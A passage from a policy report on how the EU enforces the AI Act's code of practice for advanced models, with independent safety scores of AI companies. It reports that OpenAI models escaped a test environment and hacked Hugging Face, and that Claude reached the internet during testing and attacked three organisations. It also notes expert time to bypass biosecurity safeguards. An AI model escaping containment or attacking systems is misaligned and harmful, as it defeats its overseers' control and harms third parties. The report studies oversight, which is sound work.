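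The Commission used its powers for the first time later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that it had demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. It skipped others because it was already in close contact with them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered protection against theft of the models, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

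The letters followed two serious incidents involving companies that had signed the whole code. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests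 (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

In November the Commission asked more questions, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales, or up to €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion.

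The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but legislators were probably thinking of planned trials, not escapes. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might instead count as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not cover the tests, the Commission cannot fine the companies for breaching the code, because it can fine them only for breaking the Act.

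This sequence is better evidence that the Act works than that the code does. The Commission got further with formal requests than it had with voluntary documents, since a company that ignores a request risks a fine. The code may have helped officials decide what to ask, because its measures cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring. But by early December the Commission had not publicly found that any signatory had kept or broken a commitment.

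### Independent scores

Because there are no official findings, outsiders have tried to grade the companies. Their methods differ so much that the scores cannot be used to rank the routes.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers, since one that matched the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

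The scores measure what companies publish, and companies may do more or less than that. Low marks are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. The vagueness of the promises is more worrying than the average mark. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its promises. Seven scored zero on internal audit, an obvious way to provide the assurance that Commitment 8 requires.

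The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on conduct as well as documents. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that companies' practices fell short of the standard set by the EU's code. The panel also credited Chinese companies with a stronger baseline on some indicators, because Chinese law requires them to label content and report incidents. This slightly supports binding government rules, though it concerns accountability rather than safer models.

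In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, which signed the whole code, came last. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta, which signed nothing, rose from sixth to fourth. Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its grade. However, the reviewers were not testing compliance with the code, and some of their criteria, such as military work, are unrelated to it.

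An earlier set of promises offers a test of the government-led route. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons for not describing its security measures. The companies in President Trump's 2026 Accord have until the end of December to meet their first deadlines, so there is nothing comparable to score yet.

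| Route | Independent assessment | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | None of compliance under the Act | No score | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Common specifications | None | No score | The Commission has written none for AI |
| Expert-chaired code | Future of Life Institute's panel | Practices below the code's bar | A general judgement, without a score for each measure |
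| Government-led commitments | Study of the White House commitments | Average a little over half; highest 83% | Public disclosures only |
| Developers' own frameworks | Stelling and colleagues | 8% to 34%; median 18% | Documents, not conduct |
| Consortium specifications | None for Appia | No score | Announced only in June 2026 |

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collected passages from more than a dozen companies' public documents that were relevant to each measure in a draft of the code's safety chapter, but it did not test compliance. The passages record what companies were saying before they signed the code, which helps in checking whether a company already had a safeguard that might otherwise be credited to the code.

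Governments are not well placed to do the checking either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators for the China-based World Internet Conference. Most were better at setting up institutions than at verifying what companies told them. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

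### Whether the texts have reduced risk

Adoption brings most of the benefit of a network protocol, but a company can adopt a safety rule, change its documents and even change its conduct without making an accident less likely.

The summer's incidents do not show that the code failed. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies answering the Commission's questions, rank highest on the Future of Life Institute's index. They build some of the most capable models and test them hard, so they have more chances both to have an escape and to notice one. They also disclosed what happened, while a company with weaker monitoring might have had nothing to disclose.

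Counting incidents is misleading for the same reason. Suppose companies report 5 escapes in a year when their agents run for 1 million hours, and 12 the next year, when the agents run for 6 million. The number more than doubled, but the rate fell from 5 to 2 per million hours. If a new law also required companies to report more kinds of incident, even the rate would be hard to interpret.

For a long time, the record will provide almost no evidence of whether a rule prevents catastrophes. A rule that cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would be a great success. Yet the chance of a decade without a disaster would rise only from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent, so ten quiet years would not show whether the rule had worked.

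Researchers therefore need substitutes, such as how long skilled attackers take to defeat a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This is evidence that a safeguard improved, but it does not show why. The developer may have been following a code, a law, its own policy or the institute's private advice.

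To credit a particular text with an improvement, an assessor would have to run the same attacks on models from companies that adopted it and companies that didn't, both before and after its adoption. None of the outside assessments described here made that comparison for any route. It would be difficult even with good access, because companies that sign differ from those that refuse, and all of them follow several texts at once.

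Part of the gap is a lack of verification. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, The Future Society and other groups complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission now has the legal power to do this. Its experts could test a signatory's safeguards and compare the results with the company's own report to establish whether the model matches what the company promised. They would need to repeat the test over several years to learn whether later models were becoming safer.
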